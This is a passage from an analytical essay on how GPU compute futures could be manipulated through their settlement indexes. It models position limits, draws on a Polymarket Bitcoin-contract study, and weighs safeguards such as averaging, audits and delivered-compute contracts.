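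The economists Kumar and Seppi modelled this kind of manipulation in 1992. In their model, a trader first takes a position in a cash-settled contract, then trades the underlying asset to move the settlement price. The scheme is profitable when the gain on the contracts exceeds the cost of the trades. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), dealers in both markets break even in that model, and the manipulator's profit comes from ordinary traders in the contract who have no special information.

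A simplified version of the sum shows what a position limit can do. Let x be the number of GPU-hours that the trader's contracts cover, p the index price without any interference, and v the value the trader can get from each hour rented for the scheme. If renting q hours raises the index by λq, the trader's profit is:

λqx − q(p + λq − v)

The left-hand term is the gain on the contracts, and the right-hand term is the loss on the rentals. Renting even the first hour makes sense only if λx is greater than p − v, which means:

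x > (p − v) / λ

A limit can be set at the position size above which manipulation becomes profitable. In the example, each extra 10,000 hours adds a cent to the index. If the trader can resell surplus hours for $1.50, they lose at least $1 on each, and manipulation becomes profitable for positions above a million GPU-hours, or about 1,370 contracts. If the index were ten times harder to move, the threshold would be about 13,700 contracts. The limit should therefore rise with the amount of trade that goes into the index.

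The limit also depends on who holds the contracts, because an AI developer can use the surplus hours itself, as it could after a corner. The table compares what different traders would make by renting the 100,000 hours and raising the index by 10 cents.

| Who rents the hours | Loss on the rentals | Result with 10,000 contracts | Result with 1,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculator who leaves them idle | $260,000 | $470,000 profit | $187,000 loss |
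| Speculator who resells them at $1.50 | $110,000 | $620,000 profit | $37,000 loss |
| Developer who would gladly pay $2.50 | $10,000 | $720,000 profit | $63,000 profit |

A limit of 1,000 contracts stops both speculators but not the developer. When a developer values every hour at the index price, v equals p and the threshold is zero, so no limit removes the incentive completely. A lower limit still helps, because the developer's largest possible profit is λx²/4. Halving the limit cuts that profit by three quarters, from about $133,000 at 1,000 contracts to $33,000 at 500. The risk of a fine or a lawsuit might then deter the scheme. But the developer could probably hold more than 1,000 contracts, because a typical hedge exemption would let it cover its expected needs.

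Easier resale of compute could make a price index either harder or easier to manipulate. Jasper Zhang, who runs the compute company Hyperbolic, has proposed a market where companies could sell reservations they no longer need. If it attracted many sales, index companies would have more prices to draw on, and each rental would affect the index less. But a manipulator could also resell unwanted hours at a smaller loss.

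In practice, λ is hard to estimate because nobody outside the index companies can work out how far one rental moves an index. The companies could test it by removing each rental from their past data in turn and recalculating the price. If removing one ordinary rental often shifts the index by several cents, the limit on contracts should be very low, or the contract should not trade yet.

### Evidence from five-minute Bitcoin bets

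Compute futures are too new to show whether traders will try to move the price index to profit on their contracts. Dai, Jia and Yu studied this kind of manipulation on Polymarket, a prediction market where every trade is public. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin rises over a five-minute period and nothing if it falls. A trader with a large bet on "up" can buy real Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above where it started.

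In a typical five-minute period, people traded only about 105,000 of the $1 contracts, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Yet after the launch, the net flow of orders on Binance in the final ten seconds jumped by about 50%. The jump was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of periods when the bet was close to even just before the end, which is when a push is most likely to change the result, as in the other periods.

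Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of periods, about 1,600, with the largest late burst of orders compared with normal trading. A side with a 90–100% chance of winning just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time in these periods when the late burst went against it. Using the public record, they also identified 821 accounts, out of roughly 243,000, that made $8.2 million in these periods and broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

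Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators partly by their profits, so those accounts would be expected to have made money. Large late orders could also be responses to real news. In the near-even periods, only about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds, and some of the rest may have been a real change in Bitcoin's value.

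Innocent hedging is a less convincing explanation. A dealer who has sold the bet might buy Bitcoin to cover the risk, but when a bet is almost certain to win, small changes in the Bitcoin price barely affect its value, so the dealer has little left to hedge. The late bursts overturned even such bets. A dealer would also be more likely to build up a hedge during the five minutes than to buy it all in the last ten seconds.

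The best evidence came when Polymarket changed its settlement rule. From 14 August, it settled the contract against the average Bitcoin price over the final 60 seconds instead of the price at a single moment. A push in the last ten seconds then had a sixth of its former effect, and the late burst of orders largely disappeared. In the 79 days before Polymarket began moving to an average, 921 accounts fitted the researchers' description of manipulators and made $7.4 million in the suspicious periods. Over the next 79 days, the same accounts made $8,000. Accounts chosen for past winnings usually do worse later, but that alone would hardly explain so large a fall in profits together with the change in orders.

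A longer contract period also helped. Polymarket's 15-minute contract used the same settlement rule as the original five-minute one, but late orders rose by only about 7% and the researchers found no effect on the price. Over a longer period, Bitcoin has usually moved too far from its starting price for a last-second push to change who wins.

A tiny price move can turn one of these bets from worthless to worth $1, whereas a compute futures contract gains only a cent per GPU-hour when the index rises by a cent. That makes futures less tempting to manipulate when the underlying market is as busy as Bitcoin's. Compute futures may still be tempting to manipulate, because a large futures market could depend on very few rentals.

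The study also suggests that position limits would have been a clumsy remedy on Polymarket. The suspected manipulators together made about $5,100 on average in each suspicious period. A limit low enough to deter manipulation for such small profits would have restricted many innocent bettors, while the change in the settlement rule restricted nobody's position.

### When the trader also sets the price

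A position limit caps only what a manipulator can gain on futures. A cloud company can gain much more from a rise in the index through the chips it rents out. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s on leases whose rent follows the index. A 10-cent rise brings in an extra $7.3 million a month. With a limit of 1,000 contracts, the most it could gain on futures is $73,000, so the limit would affect about 1% of its total reward.

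The company might also be able to raise the index without spending any money. Compute Desk's announcement says it builds its indexes from verified private transactions. But Perpetuals.com's *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), issued the same day by the company that runs the trading technology, says the indexes combine those transactions with prices published by specialist cloud companies. A company can change its published price without renting out any chips. Raising it normally risks losing customers, but not on a day when the company's whole fleet is already rented out. The index is therefore most exposed to this when compute is scarce, as it was in 2026.

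A futures limit could even increase a company's incentive to push the index up, by preventing it from hedging. If the company in the example hedged by selling 100,000 contracts, a 10-cent rise would cost it $7.3 million on the futures and bring in $7.3 million on the leases, so it would gain nothing from moving the index. If a strict limit allowed it to sell only 1,000 contracts, it would keep 99% of its incentive to push the index up.

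There is a good case for giving cloud companies hedge exemptions, but only up to the amount of compute whose price actually follows the index. If the same company sold 120,000 contracts, it would gain $1.46 million from every 10-cent fall, and it could cause a fall by publishing a lower price or making a few deals at low prices. The regulator would have to check the leases as well as the futures, and many fixed-price leases should not count towards the exemption until they are due for renewal.

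Many specialist cloud companies borrow against their chips, and supporters of compute futures want banks to value that collateral using the new prices. If banks did, a company near its borrowing limit would benefit from a higher index whatever its futures position, which is another reason to watch companies that hold no futures.

The CFTC recognises part of this problem in its request, which covers whether futures would change how providers publish prices, write private contracts and share out capacity, and what to do when the companies that supply the chips also supply the prices. A position limit does not resolve the second question, so regulators have to look at how companies build the index.

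### Averages, minimum counts and audits

Averaging is the simplest safeguard. Suppose a contract settles against the average of the index over 20 trading days. A 10-cent push on a single day raises the average by half a cent, so a speculator with 10,000 contracts gains $36,500 instead of $730,000, which is less than the $110,000 lost reselling the hours. Repeating the push every day would restore the full gain but cost $2.2 million.

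The developer that needs the hours loses only $10,000 a day. It could keep up the push for all 20 days at a cost of $200,000 and still be $530,000 ahead. If a cloud company raises its published price for the whole month, averaging doesn't dilute the effect. Averaging worked well against last-second pushes on Polymarket, but it does much less against someone who can afford to distort the price for weeks.

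Requiring a minimum number of transactions limits the effect of any one deal. If an index is the simple average of 20 rentals, a rental at $2 above the market price raises it by 10 cents. With 100 rentals, the same deal adds 2 cents. A single odd price would have almost no effect on a median, though a supplier responsible for 11 of 20 rentals could still set it.

Numbers are also easy to fake. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, points out that in an illiquid market, related companies can trade with each other to create an impression of demand, according to 金融界. Two companies with the same owner can rent chips to each other at any price, because the rent never leaves the group. A useful minimum would therefore count unrelated buyers and sellers, and would cap the weight of any one supplier. But when a few companies provide most of the compute, the cap would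 make the index a worse guide to what customers pay, because it would play down those companies' prices.

The rules must also cover what happens when too few deals take place. If the index company falls back on published prices, a large supplier could delay its deals to trigger that rule and then set the price itself. Carrying forward the last reliable price prevents this, but hedgers get an out-of-date settlement if rents are moving quickly. For a contract that settles over a month, using an old price for a day or two is probably the smaller problem.

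Audits deal with false prices. An auditor can check that a lease exists, that the customer paid the stated rent and that the provider supplied the chips. The auditor also needs to look for side deals, because a provider could report a lease at $3 an hour while giving the customer free storage worth 50 cents an hour, making the true price $2.50. A separate company, General Index, calculates and publishes prices for the start-up Compute Desk. This should reduce the risk of Compute Desk favouring its own clients, but it does not guarantee that the companies supplying the data are telling the truth.

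Even a perfect audit cannot show why someone paid an unusually high price for a genuine rental. The buyer may be a desperate customer or a trader holding 10,000 contracts that settle against the index. The exchange knows who holds the futures and the index company knows who did the rental, but either may lack the other's information. The CFTC asked whether exchanges should have information-sharing agreements with every marketplace and provider whose prices enter an index. I think they should, at least for settlement periods, because suspicious rentals would otherwise be very hard to identify.

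The same rule should apply to firms with links to an index company. DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to have three teams trade contracts that settle against Silicon Data's indexes. Other traders have reason to want proof that DRW cannot affect the indexes or see them early, though its backing does not mean that it has any influence over the prices or would misuse it.

Of these safeguards, a settlement average based only on verified deals between unrelated companies, with a cap on each supplier's weight, would do the most to prevent manipulation. Position limits would still be useful because they reduce the profit from any manipulation that gets through. They would need to cover every contract that uses the same index. Otherwise, if Nodal gets approval, a trader could split a position between Nodal and Cyprus, as Amaranth did between two gas exchanges. The trader could then profit in both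 places by moving Compute Desk's prices once.

### Contracts that deliver real compute

A contract can avoid a settlement index by delivering the compute itself. Akash, an online marketplace for compute, plans to test such contracts in early 2027 and open them to the public a few months later. Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* describes contracts for a particular grade of chip, in a particular region, for a calendar month. A daily auction would set the price. The system would match buyers with providers the day before the month began, then check every hour that the chips were running.

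The prices in Akash's system would come from trades that oblige somebody to supply real compute, so nobody could move them just by publishing a high price or inventing a private lease. But delivery makes it possible again to corner the market, because a buyer could acquire contracts for 2,000 B300 chips in a region where providers can supply only 1,500. If a provider stops supplying compute during the month, the system would look for a replacement on the open market, when other sellers might be competing for the same few chips.

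The familiar kind of position limit fits these contracts much better. Akash could estimate how many suitable chips the providers in each region can deliver and cap each buyer at a fraction of that number. A contract that defines the chip and the place more precisely is more useful to a customer who needs exactly that, but a trader can squeeze it by controlling fewer chips.
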